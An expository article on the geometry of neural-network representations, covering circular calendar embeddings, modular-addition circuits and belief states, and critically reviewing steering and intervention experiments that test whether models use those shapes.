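Suppose a network has a vector for each day of the week, and the dot product between two days' vectors depends only on how far apart the days are. Let it be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart, which is the farthest apart two days can be because the week wraps around.

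| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tue | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Thu | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fri | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sun | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

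A table of dot products fixes the arrangement of the points, apart from rotations and reflections. We can recover the coordinates from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of seven numbers that multiplying by the table only scales by a factor, the eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector of length 1 by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seven days' coordinates along one axis.

Each row of this table is the row above it moved one place to the right, and the eigenvectors of such a table are waves. Number the days from 0 to 6, let *θ* be a seventh of a full turn, and take the list cos(*kθj*), which completes *k* waves in a week. To multiply it by the row for day *i*, we can pair the day *d* places later with the day *d* places earlier, because both have the same similarity to day *i*. The wave's values on those two days add up to

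cos(*kθ*(*i* + *d*)) + cos(*kθ*(*i* − *d*)) = 2 cos(*kθd*) cos(*kθi*)

Every pair therefore gives a multiple of the wave's own value on day *i*, and the whole product is the original wave times

*λₖ* = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(*kθ*) + 0.3 cos(2*kθ*) + 0.1 cos(3*kθ*)]

Sine waves have the same eigenvalues, so each *k* above zero supplies two axes, which together form a plane.

| Waves per week | Eigenvalue | Number of axes | Share of variance after centring |
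|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 3.00 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 12% |

PCA first subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant part. The plane with one wave per week then holds 72% of the variance. In it, day *j* has the coordinates 0.64 cos(*θj*) and 0.64 sin(*θj*), so the days sit evenly around a circle in calendar order. The circle arises only from the table's similarities, which fall with distance. If every pair of different days had the table's average similarity, 0.33, all six remaining eigenvalues would be 0.67 and no plane would stand out.

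The other 28% also has structure. In the plane with two waves per week, the days again lie on a circle, but in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Together, this plane and the leading one give a ring that bends through extra dimensions, which Olah warned a clean PCA plot might hide.

### Do real texts have this symmetry?

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turn this argument into a theory of word embeddings. These are simple language models, such as word2vec, that learn one fixed vector for each word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that the dot products of such vectors approximate a table with the entries

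*Mᵢⱼ* = (*Pᵢⱼ* − *PᵢPⱼ*)/(½(*Pᵢⱼ* + *PᵢPⱼ*))

where *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together and *Pᵢ* is the frequency of word *i*. The entry is zero if the words meet as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often.

The theory's central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that *Pᵢⱼ*/(*PᵢPⱼ*) depends only on the distance between the two words' positions in time or space. For evenly spaced words on a cycle, Karkada and colleagues prove that the embeddings are then waves, as in the weekday example. In English Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months do depend mainly on the interval, and they fall off roughly exponentially. If we measure distance so that a full year has length 2, and *σ* says how slowly the similarity falls, the wave with *n* cycles per year has amplitude

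*aₙ* = √(2*σ*/(1 + *σ*²π²*n*²))

The slowest waves are therefore the largest, which explains why the first two principal components so often show a circle. The formula also limits how flat the circle can be. Variance is proportional to *aₙ*², so even with a very large *σ* it falls only as 1/*n*². With many closely spaced dates, the plane of the first two components can then hold at most 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance.

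Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts that their embeddings form an open curve made of waves with a non-integer number of cycles. Plotting any two of the curve's components against each other should give a Lissajous figure, the path of a point that oscillates at different rates in two directions. Karkada and colleagues found these figures in embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The curves had kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars that those years break the symmetry. A linear probe can read the year from an embedding because a sum of the waves can approximate a straight line. The theory's bound on the probe's squared error falls roughly as 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of components the probe uses.

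Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence entry between two months to zero, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because the circle comes from seasonal words across the vocabulary and not just from direct links between months. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, so changing 12 × 12 entries hardly affects them. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

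The proofs cover only word embeddings and assume that the table has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for Wikipedia. The theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but not their absolute sizes. For full language models, the evidence is that activations in Gemma 2 2B resemble the predicted shapes. Gemma's tokeniser also affects the geometry. It splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. The strongest pattern among the US states separates one-token names from two-token names.

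"May" is also a verb, and its fixed embedding lies away from the circle of months. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the distortion fades from layer to layer. Pair counts can't explain this change. The model seems to start from a shape that those counts could produce and then correct it using context.

### Interference that helps

Another explanation starts from superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that when features are independent and equally important, a small network spreads their directions out like the corners of a regular solid, which limits interference between them. The paper had no full theory of correlated features but reported that they sometimes merge.

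Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested correlated features using real text. They described each passage of Wikipedia by 10,000 zeros and ones that record which common words it contains. An autoencoder then compressed this list to *m* numbers and rebuilt it. If *wᵢ* is the vector for word *i*, and *fᵢ* is 1 when the word is present, the rebuilt value is

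ReLU(‖*wᵢ*‖²*fᵢ* + Σ (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*)*fⱼ* + *bᵢ*)

where the sum covers all other words, *bᵢ* is a constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference. For unrelated words it is noise, but "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so interference from one can help to rebuild the other. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. In 81% of test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word.

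This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If each of *d* features gets its own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to *d*, whereas projecting all the features onto their *m* leading principal components needs a total of only *m*. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection. The autoencoder placed the months on a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they accompany.

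Whether the circle appears also depends on how many dimensions the network has. For 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations, an autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own axis and the circle disappeared. In the text autoencoder, the months lost their order at a smaller width than the first ten Roman numerals did.

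In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, a circle appears even when dimensions are plentiful, because word embeddings must match the similarities between words. The autoencoder must instead recover each word separately, and separate axes are best for that once there are enough dimensions. A language model does neither exactly, so the two accounts leave open whether larger models should have clearer or fainter circles.

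### When distance along a curve means something

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proves that lengths along a representation manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept it represents. The proof assumes that each value of the concept corresponds to one point in the representation, that nearby values have nearby points and vice versa, and that the cosine similarity between the points for two nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between those values. Despite its title, the paper doesn't derive any shape from text.

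The proof rests on the squared distance between two unit vectors, which is 2 − 2*g*(*d*²). For a small step this is close to −2*g*′(0)*d*², so the step in representation space is √(−2*g*′(0)) times the step in the concept. Adding up many small steps gives the same factor for the length of the whole path, however it bends, but the straight-line distance between distant points may not scale by that factor.

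Modell and colleagues tested this on OpenAI text embeddings of dates and colours, and on GPT-2's activations for 20th-century years. Distances along the curve of dates matched the calendar well (correlation 0.97), but the evidence for colours was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent ones were further apart. The fit rose to 0.99 when they measured time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. They chose that scale after equal spacing failed, so it needs a test on another model.

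The smoothness assumption conflicts with the exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues found. Near zero, an exponential falls in proportion to *d*, not *d*², so a curve through ever more closely spaced points would be infinitely long. The conflict disappears if a model keeps only the slower waves.

Modell and colleagues also suggest that bends might be useful because they let later layers use a single matrix to compute more functions of the year, such as whether it falls in the 1960s.

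### Networks that learn to add around a circle

In toy networks, researchers can choose a task whose suitable geometry they already know. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. Each network learned a vector for every number, and these vectors lay on several circles in separate planes, with number *a* at

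(cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/59

and *k* is a whole number that differs between circles. In one circle *k* was 17, which puts 0 and 1 seventeen places apart. The neighbour of 0 is 7, because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than twice 59.

Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to get from these circles to an answer. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers. The pizza algorithm averages their positions, which gives a point inside the circle. The table shows both for 10 + 3 on a clock face, with 30 degrees per hour.

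| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the inputs | 10 at 300°, 3 at 90° | 10 at 300°, 3 at 90° |
| Combine them | Add the angles: 390°, which is 30° | Average the points: 0.26 from the centre, at 15° |
| Find the answer | 30° is the place of 1 | Double the angle: 30° is the place of 1 |

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates to add angles, since cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and attention can do this multiplication. The algorithm then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the correct answer.

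The pizza needs no multiplication. The midpoint of two numbers lies in the direction of half their sum, or exactly opposite it, and doubling the angle gives the sum in both cases. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily: for a point at distance *r* and angle *t*, *r*|cos *t*| − *r*|sin *t*| is roughly *r* cos 2*t*. The resulting score is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

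The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, this distance is zero, so the method fails. Other circles compensate because they place different pairs opposite each other. One pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a transformer with fixed attention weights, the score for the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*. When they isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the dependence on *a* − *b* was much weaker, and they classified that network as a clock.

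Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this classification in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the neurons in the same two trained networks by their value of *k* and applied PCA to each group's inputs. A clock should produce a circle at this stage, but in both networks the points filled a disc, as in the pizza. They also prove that if each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, the points can form only two shapes. The points form a disc if the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if the phases vary independently. The torus appeared in a network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side.

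Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock doesn't arise naturally. Their evidence is strong for the layer they examined, but their theorem doesn't cover later steps, and the two networks' scores still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues measured. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common method at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at regular intervals, about every fourth number when *k* is 15, and several groups together single out one answer.

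The clock and the pizza both start from circles of input vectors, so those circles could not settle this dispute. The shape formed by whole groups of neurons after the two inputs had combined was much more informative.

### Belief states

Some shapes reflect what a network can infer from its input so far. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and prints a symbol at each step that depends on the current state. Suppose it has three states, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. It then prints the letter of the state it is in with probability 0.8 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1.

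An ideal observer who sees only the letters keeps a list of probabilities for the three states, called a belief state. If all states are equally likely at first, seeing "a" changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. If the next letter is "b", they become 0.30, 0.62 and 0.08. Each belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the set of possible points to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating this can produce a fractal.

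Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict symbols from processes like this one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they report that a linear map from the activations recovers the triangle of belief states, including its fractal structure. In the example, that would be a modest finding, because the network learns to output the next letter's probabilities, which are a linear function of the belief state. More tellingly, they also found that the activations held information about later symbols that the next symbol's probabilities don't include.

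Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for similar geometry in an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions had roughly the right average and spread. As they varied the average from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve, and varying the spread moved them along another.

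They also changed the average of the numbers from 300 to 700 partway through a list. The average of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 numbers to recover. The activations passed through a region that represents high uncertainty instead of moving along the curve of averages. However, the clearest curves come from layer 14 of 16, close to the output, and the output probabilities form a similar shape. At that depth, the curve may mostly show that similar predictions have similar activations.

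### Maps learned within a prompt

Statistics in a prompt can shape a language model's representations without further training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated everyday words to the points of a grid. Their prompts listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. With enough context, the model's activations for the words formed a grid too.

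The argument about waves also applies here. The two slowest patterns on a 4 × 4 grid are half a wave from left to right and half a wave from top to bottom. Across a row, the first pattern has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so plotting the two patterns against each other gives a grid with narrower gaps at the edges. Karkada and colleagues derive the same kind of distortion from their theory and note that it matches the grids Park and colleagues observed. They suggest that the model counts which words occur together in the prompt and finds the leading patterns in those counts, but the resemblance between the grids doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

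### How much a shape proves

Word counts would lead us to expect a circle of months whether or not a model uses it for arithmetic, so finding the circle is little evidence that the model does. GPT-2, for example, has clear calendar circles but can't do calendar arithmetic. The circles may still be useful to other models, since a model can learn to use a shape that arose from word counts.

A shape is better evidence that a network uses it when the data's statistics don't predict the shape. In modular addition, each pair of numbers occurs only once, so co-occurrence doesn't predict the circles that networks learn. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to value-coding features, which are quantities the network needs for its computation, such as a sine or a coordinate. They contrast these with presence-coding features, which record only whether something is present and whose arrangement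 depends on correlations and the limited number of dimensions.

The idea was tested on a modular-addition network and on one that judged the direction from one US city to another. Keeping only the few dimensions that held the relevant quantities left accuracy at 94% for addition and 93% for directions. Removing those dimensions instead reduced it to 3% and 22%.

Few concepts in ordinary text are as uncorrelated as these inputs, so the same reasoning rarely answers the question for a language model. Researchers have to intervene instead, as Modell did with the curve of years. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have begun to trace shapes back to data statistics but know much less about the shapes' causal role.

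## Intervention experiments on circles and curves

A model may represent the weekdays in a circle only because of which words occur together in its training text. To test whether the model uses the circle, researchers move an activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and check whether the model's answer changes to match the new day.

Engels and colleagues used two sets of prompts. The weekday prompts, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", combine the seven days with delays of one to seven days. The month prompts, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", combine the twelve months with delays of one to twelve months. They took the highest-scoring day or month as the model's answer. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday prompts and 143 of the 144 month prompts correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Both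 models failed at the same sums written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so their ability depends on the calendar setting.

### Moving a day to another place on the circle

For each layer, Engels and colleagues recorded the activation at the day's name in every prompt and used PCA to reduce it to five numbers. They then fitted a circular probe, a linear map *P* from those five numbers to a point on a circle of radius 1, by minimising

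Σ ‖*PWx* − (cos(2π*a*/7), sin(2π*a*/7))‖²

where *x* is the activation, *W* contains the five principal directions and *a* is the number of the day, from 0 to 6. The reduction to five numbers guards against overfitting, since there are only 49 weekday prompts.

To change the day, they replaced the activation with

*x*′ = *x̄* + *WᵀP⁺*(*c* − *PWx̄*)

Here *x̄* is the average activation over all prompts, *c* is the new day's point on the ideal circle, and *P⁺* is the pseudoinverse of *P*, which turns two circle coordinates back into five numbers. The new activation has the chosen position on the circle and is average in every other respect, so no second copy of the old day remains at that token. It also contains nothing from a prompt that mentions the new day.

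They changed each prompt's day to each of the six other days, and each prompt's month to each of the eleven other months, for a total of 294 day interventions and 1,584 month interventions. They measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) from the original answer's logit, so a more negative difference means a more successful intervention.

As an upper bound, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that names the new day. In the early layers, setting just the two circle coordinates had almost the same effect, especially for weekdays. So for this task, those coordinates contain nearly all the information about the starting day that later layers use. The effect drops off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. Patching individual parts of the model revealed this route, and the circle experiments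 show how the information is represented along it.

Patching the circle also usually worked better than patching all five principal components, even though the five-dimensional space contains the circle's plane. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation when they patched the circle but left it unchanged when they patched the five components. The advantage therefore probably comes from removing information about the original day elsewhere in the activation, rather than from the circle itself.

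Another concern is that they fitted the probe to the same prompts they used for the test. They therefore repeated the experiment in Mistral 7B with a plane that did not depend on these prompts, which they had found by clustering the layer 8 SAE's dictionary. They still had to fit the positions of the days within the plane. The average logit difference at layer 8 was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. For a single prompt, those differences would make the new answer about 7 and 13 times as likely as the original one, respectively.

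The SAE's plane also transferred better between layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the circular probe from layer 8 gave 0.03, which is no effect. So the weekday circle in ordinary text is close to the one Mistral uses in this task, and the SAE's plane, which was found without the task, is more robust than the probe's.

### Inside and outside the circle

These interventions used only seven positions, so they would also succeed if the model treated the plane as a lookup table with seven entries and ignored the order of the days. Engels and colleagues therefore tried positions throughout the plane in layer 5 of Mistral, at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 (the circle has radius 1). They recorded the highest-scoring answer at each position.

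The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. Moving outwards from the centre generally left the day unchanged, and moving around the centre changed it. This agrees with Olah's rule that scaling a linear feature should change its intensity but not its meaning. The experiment goes further than the seven substitutions because it tests positions that the model's own activations probably never reach. However, it recorded only the top answer, so it doesn't show whether the model became less confident near the centre.

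The circle treats all seven days alike, so the starting day's position on it doesn't explain the pattern of the models' mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were one day too early, and all 18 were for delays of three days or more. With a delay of seven days, where the answer is the starting day, Mistral was wrong every time. Llama's 20 wrong answers were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The errors probably arise later, when the model combines the day with the delay, a step the intervention doesn't alter. They also make the measurement less precise, because Engels and colleagues scored interventions against the correct answers even for prompts that the model got wrong.

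### A curve of activations and a curve of answers

Wurgaft and colleagues studied how a model's answers change as an activation moves gradually from one value to another. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks. Two were calendar sums, with 49 prompts for weekdays and 84 for months. In the third, the model counted one or two letters forward in the alphabet. In the fourth, it worked out Bob's age from Alice's age and the difference between their ages, with answers from 10 to 100.

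They grouped the prompts by correct answer instead of starting value, so "Two days after Monday" and "six days after Thursday" both belong to the Wednesday group. They reduced the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32 to 64 principal components and averaged them within each group. They then fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through these averages in order.

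They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. They measured the difference between two such lists *p* and *q* with the Hellinger distance:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖/√2

where the square root applies to each probability separately. Suppose the model gives the correct day a probability of 80% and each of its neighbours 10%. The distance between its outputs for Monday and Tuesday is then 0.66, and between Monday and Wednesday 0.95. Between Monday and Thursday it is 1, the maximum, because those two outputs have no day in common. The small probabilities on neighbouring days are therefore what arranges the outputs in a ring. A model that was always certain of the correct day would have seven outputs that were all equally far apart.

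Distances along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When Wurgaft and colleagues measured straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

The high correlations are expected if both curves have the days in calendar order with roughly equal gaps, because distances along each curve are then roughly proportional to the number of days. The lower correlations are more informative about the shape. On a perfect circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances around the edge, so the figure of 0.89 for weekdays suggests that Llama's curve bends through dimensions outside the circle's plane.

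### Around the circle or straight across

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two routes for steering the model between pairs of values, such as Monday and Thursday. One route followed the spline, and the other was a straight line, as in ordinary steering, where researchers add a multiple of a fixed vector. Each route went from one value's centroid to the other's in 50 steps. They used up to 50 pairs per task and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

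The route could matter because a straight line between two days leaves the circle, and it strays furthest when the days are far apart. Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a turn apart, or 154 degrees, so the midpoint of the line between them is cos(77°), or 22%, of the radius from the centre. The midpoint is at 62% of the radius for days that are two apart and at 90% for neighbouring days.

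Along the spline, the model's answers changed in order from Monday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight routes, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single value of the concept.

A flat circle doesn't explain this jump. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is near the centre, but its angle is halfway between Tuesday's and Wednesday's. If the model read only the angle, as the sweep in Mistral suggests, the straight route would also pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. The dimensions outside the plane can account for the difference. Take the invented table of weekday similarities from the section on theory, and suppose the model scores each day by the dot product between the activation and that day's vector. After removing the part that all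 seven days share, the midpoint has these scores:

| Day | Leading plane only | All dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Thursday | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Friday and Sunday | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Saturday | −0.09 | −0.13 |

In the plane alone, Tuesday and Wednesday have the highest scores. With all the dimensions included, the top answer jumps from Monday to Thursday halfway along the route. The real model is more complicated than a set of dot products, but the example shows that a clean circle in a PCA plot can lead to a wrong prediction about steering. It may also reconcile the two experiments, because Engels and colleagues averaged out everything outside the plane.

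Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural each route was with an energy score. At each of the 50 steps, they found the point on the output curve closest to the model's output and calculated

−log Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*)

where *p* is the model's output and *q* is the closest point. The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical. The energy is the total over all 50 steps. Dividing it by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap per step, shown in the last two columns.

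| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line | Overlap along the curve | Overlap along the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The straight line's energy is 2.8 times as high on average, and the difference is statistically significant in every task. But for weekdays and months, both routes stay close to the output curve most of the time. A route that gives Monday's output for almost half its length, jumps, and then gives Thursday's would have a low energy even though it skips Tuesday and Wednesday. The energy score therefore understates how much the routes differ in the order of their answers.

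Sarfati and colleagues compared the two kinds of route for a truly continuous quantity, the average of a list of numbers. They steered from last-layer activations for lists with an average of 300 towards those for lists with an average of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the model's predictions had the intended average of 500, but their spread was much larger than the original 100. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. The intermediate values are real in this case, since the researchers could also give the model lists with an average of 500 and see what its predictions should look like.

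Wurgaft and colleagues generalise from these results by treating steering as a choice of how to measure the length of a path. If length is ordinary distance in activation space, the shortest path is a straight line. If distance counts for more where natural activations are rare, the shortest path follows the regions where they are common. If length is the amount by which the output changes along the path, the shortest path depends on how later layers respond. They propose that the last two measures give nearly the same shortest paths. In the experiments, they approximated the second measure with the fitted spline, without estimating how common activations are at every point.

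### From answers back to activations

To test this proposal, Wurgaft and colleagues took 20 points along the output curve between two values and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The path was a spline through ten adjustable points within the first 32 principal components. They started with the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted the points to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets.

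They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve with a form of *R*², which is 1 if every point lies on the curve. For weekdays, the path scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the original straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. The search had no direct information about the activation curve, so its movement towards that curve is better evidence than the steering results alone. This movement wasn't inevitable, because a weekday output has only seven probabilities that can vary freely, so at any point in a 32-dimensional space there are at least 25 independent directions in which a small step barely changes the output.

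The recovery is incomplete because many activations can produce the same output, and the search may find ones far from the curve. For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues added a penalty to keep the search from using unusually large activations. The score also ignores departures in directions that the activation curve doesn't use. Even with the penalty and this lenient score, the path for ages left more than half of the variation unexplained. Matching the outputs therefore tends to bring the search closer to the activation curve but doesn't guarantee that it will find it, and the tendency is weak for ages.

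### Grids, cylinders and a moving car

A curve has one coordinate, so Wurgaft and colleagues also tested surfaces, which have two. They used Park and colleagues' task, in which a model learns a grid of unrelated words from its prompt. One grid was 5 × 5, and the other was 9 × 9 with two opposite edges joined to make a cylinder. After 2,048 words, the model's activations reflected these arrangements.

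The researchers fitted one surface to the activations and another to the outputs, using each word's known place on the grid as its coordinates. Distances along the first surface correlated with distances along the second at 0.99 for both arrangements. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlation fell to 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row in the model's output while the column stayed nearly constant, and steering along the other changed the column. Steering along straight lines again produced jumps in the output.

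This is a useful extension because the neighbouring words had no such relationship in the training text. Two coordinates and a surface are also a shorter description than a vector for each word. But the researchers supplied the coordinates from their knowledge of the grid, so the experiment doesn't show how to find a suitable surface for an unfamiliar concept.

A second coordinate can also represent uncertainty. Wurgaft and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on weekday sums, grouped by delay (1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days). The model was less certain about longer delays, and the groups formed a stack of circles, like a curved cylinder. In the first three groups, steering around the circle kept the answers in calendar order, and the answers were more spread out in each successive group.

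The last test used a network that predicts video frames from Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. An encoder turns each frame into a vector of 64 activations, and these vectors lie along a curve in order of the car's position. The curve nearly closes because the encoder gives similar activations to frames of the car at the left-hand wall and at the goal. When the researchers steered along the curve from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the goal, the decoded images showed the car moving smoothly uphill. When they steered along a straight line between the same positions, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination.

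Those images are good evidence, but the numerical results are almost circular. The "output" in this test was not a frame from the network. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the probability of each position from the distance between the activation and that position's centroid:

*p*(*b*) ∝ exp(−‖*v* − *μ_b*‖/0.5)

where *v* is the activation and *μ_b* is the centroid for position *b*. Distances along the activation and output curves then had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. In the reverse test, the recovered path's average distance from the activation curve was 0.29, compared with 2.22 for the straight line. Both results are what we would expect when the output is itself a measure of closeness to the points that define the activation curve.

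### Steering after the answer is known

The language experiments have a related limitation, because the model has probably already worked out the answer by layer 28. Engels and colleagues traced month sums in Llama 3 8B, a similar model, and found that the answer forms at the final token around layers 20 to 25. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished forming the geometry. Moving an activation from Monday to Thursday at that point replaces one finished answer with another, rather than changing a quantity that the model then uses in a calculation. Wurgaft and colleagues list the lack of tests that change such a quantity among their limitations.

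A match between activations and answers is also easier to get this close to the output, because few layers remain to transform the activation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that steering at layer 2 produces steps instead of smooth changes.

The definition of a natural output also favours the spline. The spline through the activations and the curve that defines natural outputs both pass through averages from the same prompts, grouped by the same correct answers. The spline route from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the straight route misses, so it is unsurprising that the model answers Tuesday and then Wednesday along the spline. Between the averages, both curves are interpolations, and the outputs that count as natural there may not have been produced by any prompt.

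The two routes differed in more than their shape. Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 principal components of each prompt's activation when they steered along the spline, but overwrote the whole activation when they steered along the straight line. It isn't clear which route this difference helped, and a straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

A better test of the curve itself would compare steering along it with steering along straight segments from each centroid to the next. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) steered along such segments at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, for continuous quantities such as temperature and colour. On a weekday circle, the segments would always stay at least 90% of the radius from the centre, so their effects might be hard to tell apart from those of a smooth curve.

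The experiments by Engels and colleagues give more evidence about computation, because they changed the starting day in early layers, before the model had added the delay. The results show that the addition takes its input from a position on a circle, but not that the model adds by rotating that circle. A mechanism that first converted the angle into one of seven separate signals would pass the same test.

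A component-based account can explain much of what Wurgaft and colleagues found about the model's final answer. If each day had its own direction and no curve connected them, setting the activation to Tuesday's average would still produce Tuesday, and moving through the averages in calendar order would still produce the days in order. The predictions of the component-based and geometric accounts differ only for points between the averages.

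## Whether the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything

The weekday curve in Wurgaft and colleagues' steering experiments passes through only seven measured points. A spline fills in the rest, and it would draw an equally smooth curve through seven unrelated points. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent something, such as midnight, or it might be a point that no input ever produces.

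Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that points all along such a curve correspond to meaningful values. To test it, they check whether some inputs produce activations between those for the days, and whether moving an activation there changes the model's behaviour as an intermediate value would.

In Modell's definitions, a function *φ* gives each value of a concept its own point, and the points form a manifold only if *φ* is continuous. If the possible values form a circle, the manifold is a loop. But if the values are seven separate days, any function on them counts as continuous, and the result is seven isolated points. The definitions don't determine which kind of concept a model uses, so treating the days as a circle is an assumption.

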